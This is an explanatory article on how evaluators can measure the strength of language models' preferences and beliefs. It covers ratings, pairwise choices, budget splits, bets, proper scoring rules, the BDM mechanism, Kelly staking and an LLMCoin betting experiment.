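# Measuring the strength of language models' preferences with bets and budget allocations

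## What is a graded preference, and how can a model be asked for one?

A graded preference has a strength as well as a direction, so a model may favour A over B by a lot or by a little. Language models' answers often favour one charity, political position or way of treating a user over another. Researchers who evaluate models want to know what these preferences are, and they usually just ask the model. One way to estimate a preference's strength is to give the model fictional money or points and see where it puts them.

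Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes one view that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack, and another that anything is a preference if it plays the right part in producing behaviour. An evaluator can test whether a model's answers follow a pattern that numbers describe well without settling this dispute.

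### One question in six formats

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a model regards three charities. One hands out mosquito nets, one runs a school library and one shelters stray dogs. Here are six ways to ask, with invented answers.

| Format | What the evaluator asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is each charity, from 0 to 10? | Nets 9, library 7, dogs 6 |
| Ranking | Put the three in order. | Nets, library, dogs |
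| Pairwise choice | Which would you rather fund, the nets or the library? | Nets |
| Price | You hold $100. How much would you pay, at most, to move a grant from the library to the nets? | $20 |
| Budget allocation | Divide 100 points among the three. | 60, 30, 10 |
| Bet | Will the net charity reach its fundraising target this year? Stake up to 100 points. | Yes, 60 |

The ranking is an ordinal preference: an order without distances. Economists often write such an order with a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. For an ordinal preference any numbers in the right order will do. 3, 2, 1 serves as well as 1000, 2, 1. A cardinal preference also fixes how the gaps compare, much as the step from 41°C to 43°C equals the step from 27°C to 29°C. (To say "twice as good"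 one needs more still, a scale with a natural zero.)

The classic way to measure the gaps uses gambles, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The experimenter sets the utility of funding the nets at 1 and of funding the dogs at 0, then offers the agent a choice between funding the library for certain and a gamble that funds the nets with probability *p* and the dogs otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so if the agent is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the library's utility is 0.7. The experimenter states the probability, so the preference is the only unknown, provided that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

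Measuring the strength of preferences is useful because a ranking is of little help when getting one thing means giving up another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far ahead if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2. They prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

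They write about human feedback, but an evaluator who studies a model's own values faces the same problem. Knowing that a model ranks honesty above kindness is not enough to predict whether it would tell a trivial truth that hurts someone badly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) study such trade-offs in *Utility Engineering* by estimating exchange rates between the things a model values.

Ratings are mostly not cardinal, even though they look it. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, one out of five is not meaningfully a fifth as good as five out of five. The scale may also drift from one option to the next, so a 7 for the library and a 7 for the dogs, given in separate conversations, may not mean the same thing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) weighs this drawback against the number of calls needed. A direct rating from 0 to 5 takes one call per option for each quality of interest, while the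 pairwise method takes about thirty.

Pairwise choices avoid the drifting scale because every comparison is local, but a single choice reveals very little about the strength of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two descriptions of the world, ask which it would prefer and allow only "A" or "B". The model might answer "A" whether its preference is strong, faint or absent. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to forced choice for this reason and add two answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Unlike a ranking, pairwise choices can expose a cycle, in which the model prefers the nets to the library, the library to the dogs and the dogs to the nets.

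Repetition recovers some of what a single choice loses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) sets out a procedure:

1. Give the two items random letters as labels.
2. Ask in both orders and in several wordings.
3. Sample many answers to each prompt and discard the unreadable ones.
4. Count the wins.

A statistical model then turns the counts into scores. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If the nets beat the library in 73% of answers, the gap between their scores is about 1, and at 99% it is about 4.6.

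These gaps probably do not measure strength. They do so only if people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, and Whitfill and Slocum give a good counterexample. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only in that one corrects an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer replaces dangerous medical advice with sound advice. People will pick the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry gap is the same, even though the medical correction matters far more.

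Prices could measure the strength of a preference in a real unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better of two answers, reasoning that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They state the assumption this requires, that every extra dollar is worth the same to the person. An evaluator can also infer a price from a model's choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a model acts as a travel assistant and chooses between options, and a statistical model estimates from those choices how much money the assistant implicitly trades for a given feature. Either way, the price depends both on how much the model wants the thing being priced and on how much it wants to keep the money.

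The total in a budget allocation is fixed, so one more point for the library means one less for something else, and a single answer compares all three charities. But the answer doesn't show how much the model values them overall. A model that values all three highly and a model that thinks them all nearly worthless can both write 60, 30, 10. A favourite split also doesn't determine how the agent would judge other splits. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), a study of human participants, gives the example of a person whose ideal is 40, 30, 30 and who must choose between 55, 35, 10 and 20, 15, 65. The first is closer to the ideal in total, differing by 40 points rather than 70, but it gives the last item only a third of its ideal amount, while the second gives every item at least half. The ideal split alone doesn't show which of the two the person would prefer.

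The bet instead concerns how likely the model thinks an outcome is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a model starts with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin. It predicts whether another model will answer a maths or logic question correctly and stakes between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. It gains the stake if the prediction is correct and loses it otherwise. In the charity example, 60 points on "yes" reflects how likely the model thinks the net charity is to reach its target, as well as the payoff rule, which turns the stake and outcome into a gain or loss. It doesn't show that the model likes the charity. The same model could bet heavily on the dog shelter's success and still prefer to fund nets.

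Most of these formats collect a stated preference, which is what a model says it prefers. A revealed preference is what the model's choices in concrete situations imply it prefers. Mahajan and colleagues measure stated preferences by having models compare values in the abstract, and revealed preferences by putting them in detailed moral dilemmas where they must act. A budget allocation falls somewhere between the two because it has the form of a choice but usually has no consequences.

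### Reading a number from a model

A model generates an answer such as "60" token by token rather than retrieving a stored number. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw. The same question can therefore produce 60 one time and 55 the next. An evaluator can read a single answer, average many answers, or look at the token probabilities.

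*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which the model writes a score of 3, while its token probabilities are 90% for a 3 and 10% for a 4, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. On another run of the same query, the model again writes 3, but the probabilities are 82% and 18%, so the average is 3.18. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, take the same kind of average of a model's ratings of its own happiness on a scale from 0 to 9. In one conversation, the written answer is 5 and the average is 5.29.

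Decimal scores are useful because whole numbers produce ties. Two options may both have 3 as their most likely score, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) argues that their averages can still show a slight preference. A yes/no answer loses even more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the written verdict as one bit left over from the probabilities behind it, and instead uses the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

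Evaluators often can't get these token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* deals with a commercial service that reveals only the twenty most likely tokens. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) had to do without the probabilities for one leading model because its interface doesn't provide them. The probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a number, because they depend on that particular reasoning and the model might have reasoned differently. They are also harder to use for stakes and splits, since a stake of 14,800 coins may span several tokens and each figure in a split such as 60, 30, 10 depends on the ones before it.

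So averaging many samples is often the practical choice for stakes. The evaluator should also keep the individual answers, since an average of 60 can come from a model that always writes 60 or from one that alternates between 20 and 100.

### Belief, confidence and preference

An evaluator can find out what a model believes by asking it to state a probability in words or digits. Converting between the two can change the probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has a model choose a word for a number between 0 and 100 and then, in a separate query, a number for that word. The difference between the two numbers is the "roundtrip error". Researchers also call a stated probability verbalized confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes it from token confidence, which comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

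Stated probabilities can be checked against events. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A bare yes or no gives much less to check. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes/no prediction. Preferences have no counterpart to calibration, because no event can show that a model should have given the nets 50 points instead of 60. An evaluator can only check whether the figure fits the model's other answers and choices.

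Now suppose a model has 100 points and stakes 60 of them.

- **Belief about a fact.** The evaluator presents the claim that the net charity reached its target last year. The model stakes 60 points on "true" because it thinks the claim is probably true.
- **Confidence in its own judgement.** The evaluator shows two fundraising letters, asks which is better written and lets the model back its verdict with points. The model picks one letter and stakes 60 because it is fairly sure of the verdict.
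- **Preference between outcomes.** The evaluator asks the model to divide the points among the three charities. The model gives 60 to the nets because that is the outcome it most favours.

Confidence is easy to mix up with probability and with strength of preference. A model can put the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 50% and be entirely sure of that judgement. It can also be certain that one letter is better than another when the only difference is a misplaced comma, so a large bet that the letter is better doesn't necessarily indicate a strong preference for it.

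Many real decisions combine belief and preference. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the textbook account, in which an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*θ*) *u*(*a*, *θ*). Here *θ* runs over the possible states of the world, *P* is the agent's belief and *u* its preference. Suppose a grant for nets does good only if the shipment clears customs. A model that puts the chance at 30% and values success at 100 gets an expected utility of 30, as does a model that puts the chance at 60% and values success at 50. Both would make the same decision about the grant, so an evaluator who sees only the decision can't tell which model is which.

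One remedy is to fix the payoffs and ask for the same belief in many forms. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) does this with numerical probabilities, verbal scales, decisions and bets, and treats the belief as a hidden quantity behind all the answers. Some of the questions give a decision threshold, the probability above which the agent should act. Others give the penalties for mistakes, or betting odds. A threshold of 33% is equivalent to a rule that penalizes missing a real case twice as heavily as a false alarm. It is also equivalent to a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, which breaks even when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/3. An agent that maximizes expected utility should therefore start to act, or accept the bet, at the same probability in all three versions.

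The money in such experiments is almost always fictional. A model cannot spend LLMCoin, and the budgets it allocates are not actually spent. Todasco instructs the model to maximize its final balance, so the size of its bets is informative only to the extent that it follows that instruction and treats the coins as worth having. Experimenters can pay human subjects and generally assume that they want more money. Yamin and colleagues think such an assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive inside a simulation. A model that ignores the instruction will still write a number when asked for one, but 60 points is then about as informative as a rating of 6 out of 10.

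## When does the size of a stake measure strength of preference or belief?

An evaluator interpreting a stake of 60 points has to know what the agent gets for the sixtieth point and what it would have got by putting that point elsewhere. Both depend on the payoff rule. With the same values and beliefs, an agent that always does what is best for itself will put all its points on one option under some rules and spread them under others.

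### Dividing a budget

Suppose an agent has 84 credits to divide among the three charities, and values the nets at 4, the library at 2 and the dogs at 1.

If those are the values of a single credit, and every credit does as much good as the last, the agent should give all 84 to the nets. Moving one credit to the library would lose 4 units of value and gain 2. The allocation shows which charity the agent values most but not how far apart the values are, since an agent with values of 4, 3.9 and 1 would also give all 84 credits to the nets.

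Now suppose that value grows with the logarithm of the credits, so that doubling a charity's funding adds the same amount of value however much it already has. The agent maximizes 4 ln *x* + 2 ln *y* + ln *z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the credits for the nets, the library and the dogs. The next credit is worth 4/*x* for the nets, 2/*y* for the library and 1/*z* for the dogs. The agent can gain by moving credits until these values are equal, which happens at 48, 24 and 12 credits, where each value is 1/12. The credits are now in the ratio 4:2:1, the same as the weights in the agent's formula, so the evaluator can infer the relative strength of the preferences from the split.

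Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed as a way for voters to show how much they care, makes each extra vote cost more instead. A voter pays *n*² credits for *n* votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The *n*th vote alone costs roughly 2*n* credits. If each extra vote for a charity is worth the same to the agent, it should buy votes until the cost of the last one is proportional to the charity's value, which makes the number of votes roughly proportional to that value too. With 84 credits, it buys 8, 4 and 2 votes, for 64, 16 and 4 credits.

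| What the agent gets for its credits | Nets | Library | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to credits | 84 credits | 0 | 0 |
| Value proportional to the logarithm of credits | 48 credits | 24 | 12 |
| Quadratic voting | 8 votes (64 credits) | 4 votes (16) | 2 votes (4) |

Under quadratic voting, the evaluator has to compare votes rather than credits. The agent values the nets four times as much as the dogs, but an evaluator who compared credits would put the ratio at sixteen.

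Evaluators have to infer how much a model values each option from how it splits its credits, and the result depends on the rule that converts credits into value. A split of 48, 24 and 12 implies values in the ratio 4:2:1 if value grows with the logarithm of credits, but 2:1.4:1 if it grows with the square root. When a prompt tells a model to divide 100 points without saying what a point does, the model has to guess the rule, and the evaluator has to guess which rule the model used.

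### Belief from betting odds

The usual way to infer a belief from a bet is to look at the odds an agent will accept, and only secondarily at how much it stakes. Ramsey proposed this in 1926. He used the same kind of gamble that measures utility, but started from known utilities and solved for the probability. Suppose an agent values A at 1, B at 0.7 and C at 0, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A if a claim is true and C if it is false. Its degree of belief in the claim must be 0.7.

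That calculation requires utilities, and measuring utilities requires a probability. Ramsey avoided this circularity by looking for one claim that the agent believes to degree one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the derivation. Suppose an agent prefers A to C and is offered either "A if the claim is true, C otherwise" or "C if the claim is true, A otherwise". If the agent is indifferent, and *P* is its degree of belief in the claim, then *P* × *u*(A) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(C) equals *P* × *u*(C) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(A). Because the agent prefers A to C, this is possible only when *P* is 1/2, whatever the exact utilities are.

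The claim also has to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it is true. The outcome of a coin toss probably qualifies, but "The net charity reached its target" doesn't if the agent favours nets. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a later theorem that doesn't require such claims.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who developed similar ideas independently of Ramsey, measured belief with prices. If an agent would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 when a claim is true, its degree of belief in the claim is 0.7. The agent's prices must also be consistent. An agent that would pay 60 cents for a ticket on "true" and 60 cents for a ticket on "false" can spend $1.20 on a pair that always returns $1. An evaluator can spot this mistake without knowing whether the claim is true. Inferring belief from price assumes that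 the agent values money linearly, so that losing $1 hurts as much as gaining $1 helps.

### How much to bet

Let *p* be the agent's probability for an event and *q* the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Even odds correspond to a price of 0.5. A dollar buys 1/*q* tickets, which the agent expects to return *p*/*q* dollars, so the agent expects to profit whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

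A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, should stake everything it has on any bet with a positive expected profit. At even odds with *p* = 0.8, each dollar staked returns $1.60 on average. On a fair coin with heads priced at 0.25, each dollar staked on heads returns an average of $2. The agent would stake everything on either bet, and also on an even-odds bet with *p* = 0.51, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about its confidence from the size of its stake. By this reasoning, a model in Todasco's LLMCoin experiment that wants the highest average final balance should stake the maximum on every prediction it thinks is more likely right than wrong.

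Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, explained why a sensible gambler might not bet everything. He imagined someone who gets baseball results before the bookmakers do, over a private wire that is sometimes wrong. Betting the whole bankroll each time maximizes the average outcome. If the wire is right 80% of the time, the average after ten even-money bets is about 110 times the starting sum. But the gambler goes broke in 89% of cases, and the average comes entirely from the 11% in which all ten bets win and the gambler ends with 1,024 times the starting sum.

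Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* of the bankroll, which becomes 1 + *f* times as large after a win and 1 − *f* times as large after a loss. Over many bets the growth rate approaches *p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). It is highest when its derivative is zero, so *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.8 the gambler stakes 60% of the bankroll. After eight wins and two losses, the bankroll is nearly seven times its original size.

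For an event priced at *q*, the same method gives *f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If heads on the fair coin is priced at 0.25, the stake is 0.25/0.75, or a third of the bankroll. At even odds, the stake would be zero. The bettor has the same belief about the coin in both cases, and bets in the first only because heads is priced below its probability. So a Kelly stake measures the gap between belief and price, and an evaluator who doesn't know the price can't recover the belief from the stake.

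In one version of the game, the gambler's beliefs can be read directly from the bets. Kelly shows that if the bookmaker takes no cut and the gambler must spread the whole bankroll over all the outcomes, the best division is in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. If heads is priced at 0.25 and tails at 0.75, a gambler who thinks they are equally likely puts half on each. Heads then doubles the bankroll and tails leaves two thirds of it. Staking a third of the bankroll on heads and keeping the rest gives the same results, so the answers 33 in one format and 50–50 in the other are the same position.

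A one-off bettor whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also choose Kelly stakes. Kelly relied only on the gambler's winnings compounding and didn't assume any such utility. In his example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. To get Kelly stakes from a model, an evaluator therefore has to tell it either that the bets compound over a long series or that its utility is logarithmic.

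A bettor who follows the rule also does worse if it is overconfident. If it believes 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7, it stakes 80% at even odds, twice the right amount, and its bankroll shrinks by about 7% per bet in the long run even though the odds favor it. This matters for language models because five older ones overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%, according to *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025).

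### Scoring rules

An evaluator can ask for a probability directly instead of inferring it from a stake, and pay according to how well the probability matches the outcome. The payment formula is called a scoring rule, and it is "proper" if reporting the true belief gives a risk-neutral agent the highest average payment.

The obvious scoring formula isn't proper, meaning that an agent can score higher on average by misreporting its belief. Suppose an agent divides 100 points between "true" and "false" and keeps whatever it put on the correct answer. If its belief in "true" is 0.7, an honest split of 70 and 30 earns 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 on average, but putting all 100 on "true" earns 70. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where all 84 went to the nets. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of such methods, points out that an agent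 with logarithmic utility would split the points honestly.

The best-known proper rule, the quadratic rule, pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *r*² if it is false, where *r* is the reported probability. For an agent with belief *p*, the average payment is (*p*² − *p* + 1) − (*p* − *r*)². The report affects only the second term, a penalty that is zero only when *r* = *p*. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

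Leonard Savage, an American statistician, worked out the general form of proper rules in 1971. A rule is proper when the agent's best average payment, plotted against its belief, forms a curve that bends upwards throughout, and each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at the reported belief. Many formulas meet this condition, including the logarithmic rule. It pays ln *r*, where *r* is now the probability that the agent gave to whatever actually happened, regardless of how the agent spread the rest. An agent that gave zero to what happened loses an infinite amount, so experimenters have to cap the loss. As Schlag and colleagues note, the rule is then no longer strictly proper.

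The quadratic rule gives a weak incentive to correct small errors, since a report that is off by 0.1 lowers the expected payment by only 0.01. Risk aversion also pulls reports towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever happens. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the payment and whose belief is 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.74.

Savage saw that bigger payments make an expert think harder but also push the expert to report numbers that partly reflect attitudes to money. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's article, quotes the passage at length. Savage hoped that small or even "purely symbolic" payments would be enough.

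Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that, in theory, the distortion vanishes as the payments approach zero, provided the agent has no other stake in the event. But Schlag and colleagues report a proof by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich that smaller payments can make the bias worse for some kinds of risk aversion. The difference probably lies in what the agent counts as its wealth. A few cents barely matter to someone with savings, but a model whose only wealth is a fictional bankroll may treat a bankroll of 10 coins the same as one of 10,000.

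Scoring rules also work only if someone eventually learns the outcome. In Savage's example, a geologist advises a company on whether to drill. If the company drills only when the geologist expects oil, nobody tests the pessimistic forecasts. No event can prove a preference right or wrong, so a scoring rule can reward an honest probability but not an honest budget allocation.

### Truthful prices

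For preferences, economists use a price mechanism. Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, a reprint of a 1964 paper written with Jacob Marschak, is its source, and economists call it the BDM method after the three of them. In the selling version it goes like this:

1. The agent owns an object and states the lowest price it would accept.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between 0 and 100.
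3. If the random price is at least as high as the stated one, the agent sells at the random price.
4. Otherwise the agent keeps the object.

The stated price determines only whether a sale takes place, so the agent can't raise the amount it receives by asking for more. Suppose the object is worth 60 to the agent. If it asks for 80 and the random price is 70, it misses a sale that would have gained it 10. If it asks for 40 and the random price is 50, it sells for 10 less than the object is worth to it. Asking for 60 avoids both mistakes.

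People find it hard to see which price is best for them to name. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people a virtual object that they could either sell or exchange for a known amount, 60 units for half of them and 30 for the rest. Only 10 of the 75 people in the 60-unit group and 4 of the 75 in the 30-unit group named a best price. Most people asked for too much. The average price was still clearly higher in the 60-unit group, at 73 against 54, so Späth recommends the method for comparing objects but not for finding the exact value of one.

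The mistakes also lost people little money. Asking for 80 instead of 60 lowers the average payoff from 68.1 to 66.2 units, a difference worth about two euro cents in this experiment. Späth found that people who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name a best price, which suggests that misunderstanding played a part. *Explaining the BDM* recommends presenting the mechanism as a list of simple choices, such as the object or 1 unit, then the object or 2 units. The experimenter then picks one line at random and carries out the person's choice.

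The mechanism also assumes that the agent knows what the object is worth to it. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study people who could find this out only with effort, as with a new product. They add an earlier stage in which participants predict the average price everyone will state and receive a bonus set by a proper scoring rule. A large enough bonus gives people reason to learn about the product, and if their remaining errors are unrelated, those errors average out. Repeated answers from one language model may well share errors, so averaging the answers wouldn't have the same benefit.

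### Matching probabilities

An evaluator can measure beliefs with the price mechanism by selling a ticket that pays 100 if a claim is true. A risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.8 values the ticket at 80. But if the agent's utility is the square root of its money, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same utility as receiving 64 for certain. The agent would state a price of 64, and the evaluator would wrongly infer a belief of 0.64.

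The matching-probability mechanism replaces the price with a chance of winning. Schlag and colleagues trace it to a 1973 paper and describe several later versions.

1. The evaluator fixes one prize, say 100 coins, and one claim.
2. The agent reports a probability *r*, at which it would be indifferent between winning the prize if the claim is true and winning it in a lottery with chance *r*.
3. The evaluator draws a number *s* at random between 0 and 1.
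4. If *s* is greater than *r*, the agent gets a lottery that pays the prize with chance *s*.
5. Otherwise it gets the bet, which pays the same prize if the claim is true.

Suppose the agent believes the bet has an 80% chance of winning. If it reports 0.6 and the draw is 0.7, it gets a 70% lottery instead of the bet. If it reports 0.9 and the draw is 0.85, it gets the bet instead of an 85% lottery. For a report *r* and a belief *p*, its overall chance of winning is (1 − *r*²)/2 + *rp*, which is highest at *r* = *p*. In this example, the chance is 82% if it reports 0.8 and 80% if it reports 0.6.

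Risk aversion has no effect because the agent either wins the prize or gets nothing, so its utility for amounts between 0 and 100 coins doesn't matter. If the prize has utility *u* and winning nothing has utility 0, the agent's expected utility is *u* times its chance of winning. Cautious and reckless agents therefore both do best by maximizing that chance. The same method works for other scoring rules, as long as their payments have an upper and a lower limit. The experimenter pays in lottery tickets for a single prize, and the score determines how many tickets the agent gets.

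### What a single stake leaves open

Most experiments use plain stakes, whose size depends on belief, price, attitude to risk and any interest the agent has in the event itself. Different combinations of these factors can produce the same stake, which economists call an identification problem. The four bettors below each stake a third of their bankroll on an event. The last has a utility of −1/*w*, where *w* is its wealth, which makes it more cautious than a logarithmic bettor.

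| Belief | Price of the ticket | Utility | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.50 | ln *w* | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | ln *w* | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | ln *w* | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −1/*w* | 1/3 |

The evaluator usually sets the price and therefore knows it, which rules out some of these. The first and last rows remain indistinguishable.

Stakes are an even less reliable measure of belief when the bettor already has an interest in the event. Suppose a bettor with logarithmic utility has 100 coins, thinks an event has a 50% chance, and will receive another 50 coins if it happens. At even odds it should bet 25 coins against the event, which leaves it with 125 coins either way. An evaluator who didn't know about the extra 50 would infer that the bettor thought the event unlikely. Kadane and colleagues call the absence of such interests the no-stakes condition, and show that even lottery-based methods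 can fail without it when utility isn't linear. For a language model, the interest might be a preference about the world. A model that wants the net charity to succeed might bet on its success more heavily than its belief warrants, or bet against it as a sort of insurance.

One solution is to fix the model's belief by stating the probability. For example, the evaluator describes a bag with 80 red balls out of 100 and records how much the model stakes on red at even odds. Staking 60% of its budget fits logarithmic utility, and staking a third fits −1/*w*. If the model treats both kinds of bet alike, the evaluator can then use that utility to interpret its stakes on claims with no stated probability. Schlag and colleagues describe a similar method that Theo Offerman and colleagues used with people. Offerman's team recorded what participants reported about throws of two ten-sided dice, where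 the chances are known, and used the resulting curve to correct reports about other events. The correction failed in the middle of the probability scale, because many participants answered 0.5 for a whole range of chances.

Varying the odds also separates belief from caution. An agent with a smooth utility function and no other interest in the event starts to bet as soon as the price drops below its belief, however risk-averse it is, because a small enough bet carries almost no risk. Caution affects how fast the stake grows as the price falls further. With a belief of 0.8, both the logarithmic bettor and the −1/*w* bettor stake nothing at a price of 0.8. At 0.7 they stake 33% and 18%, and at 0.5 they stake 60% and 33%. An evaluator can therefore infer the belief from the price at which betting stops and the attitude to risk from how the stake grows below that price. This seems the most useful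 of the repairs for language models because it needs only more questions, though the evaluator would still misjudge a model that avoids small bets out of habit.

The evaluator can also state the utility function in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to maximize the expected logarithm of its final balance. A stake *f* at price *q* then implies a belief of *q* + *f*(1 − *q*). But *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that knowing the utility function isn't always enough to recover the belief, because some agents distort probabilities when they decide, for example by treating a 5% chance as 10%. A scoring rule adapted to such an agent's utility elicits the distorted probability, and the evaluator needs a further procedure to infer the belief from it.

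Budget allocations need the same corrections. Telling the model that each charity's benefit grows with the logarithm of its credits makes its split informative about how much it values each charity. Evaluators can also vary how much a credit buys for each option and check whether one utility function fits all the splits, which the consistency score measures.

### Does it matter that the money is fictional?

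All these arguments depend on the model wanting fictional coins, which is uncertain. Even the matching-probability mechanism works only if the agent prefers the prize to nothing, because an agent that doesn't care about the prize has no reason to choose one report over another. The proofs that honest reporting is the best strategy therefore don't automatically apply to language models.

A payoff rule can still be useful as an instruction. Schlag and colleagues mention Charles Vlek's argument that hypothetical payoffs may matter even for people, because they encourage a particular way of thinking and bring the subject's aims closer to the experimenter's. In an example they give, people asked for a range that was very likely to contain the right answer tended to give ranges that contained it only about half the time, apparently because they thought a narrower range was more helpful. The request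 alone was too vague, and a payoff rule would have specified how to trade width against accuracy.

By telling a model which payoff to maximize, an evaluator can test whether its answers are coherent, regardless of the model's own preferences. Suppose a model says a claim has an 80% chance of being true and can bet on it at even odds. If told to maximize the expected logarithm of its balance, it should stake 60% of its coins. If told to maximize the expected balance, it should stake everything. A model that stakes 60% both times isn't using the payoff rule. For budgets, the evaluator can assign the three charities values of 4, 2 and 1 and check whether the split moves from 48, 24 and 12 to 84, 0 and 0 when the benefit of each extra credit changes from diminishing to constant.

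Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that knows Kelly's formula can write "80%", calculate 2 × 0.8 − 1 and stake 60, in which case the stake gives no information beyond the stated probability. Asking for the probability and the stake in separate conversations helps a little, because the model can't calculate one from its earlier answer. A match then shows at least that the model arrived at the same probability twice.

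## Are models more often right when they bet more?

Todasco's LLMCoin experiment tests this directly, because the models chose the size of each bet. Three predictor models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models had answered each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. A typical question was whether 9,835,109 is prime. The predictors saw the questions and a short description of each answering model's size and abilities, but not its name.

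A run had four rounds of 25 questions, with 150 predictions per round and 600 in all. Between rounds, the predictor was told which of its predictions had been right. Todasco ran each predictor three times with bets and three times without, for 5,400 predictions per condition. With bets, a predictor started with 1,000,000 LLMCoin and could stake up to 100,000 on each prediction, but its total stakes in a round could not exceed its current bankroll.

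The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. If betting made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time (p = .089), so this is weak evidence that betting helps. The prompts also differed in more than the money, since one addressed the model as a careful forecaster and the other as an expert gambler.

The relationship between stake and accuracy is much more striking.

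| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models lost only 2 of their 170 largest bets. Todasco concludes that stakes give a useful signal of confidence that a bare yes or no doesn't. But the models were not asked for probabilities in either condition, so we can't tell whether the stakes contain more information than an answer such as "80%" would. We also can't check calibration in the strict sense, because a stake of 20,000 coins doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

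### Other explanations for the pattern

Stakes and accuracy may have risen together partly because both grew over the four rounds.

| Round | Average bankroll at the start | Coins available per bet | Correct with bets | Correct without bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 6,700 | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 10,000 | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 17,300 | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 4.3 million | 28,700 | 87.2% | 82.3% |

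A predictor that couldn't tell which of its predictions were safest, and always spread its whole bankroll evenly, would bet about 6,700 coins at a time in the first round and 28,700 in the last. Its larger bets would still be right more often, because it would have learned about the answering models by the last round. Accuracy in the three lower stake bands ranges from 74% to 89%, close to the range of 75% to 87% across rounds, so the differences between those bands may reflect this learning rather than an ability to tell which predictions are safest.

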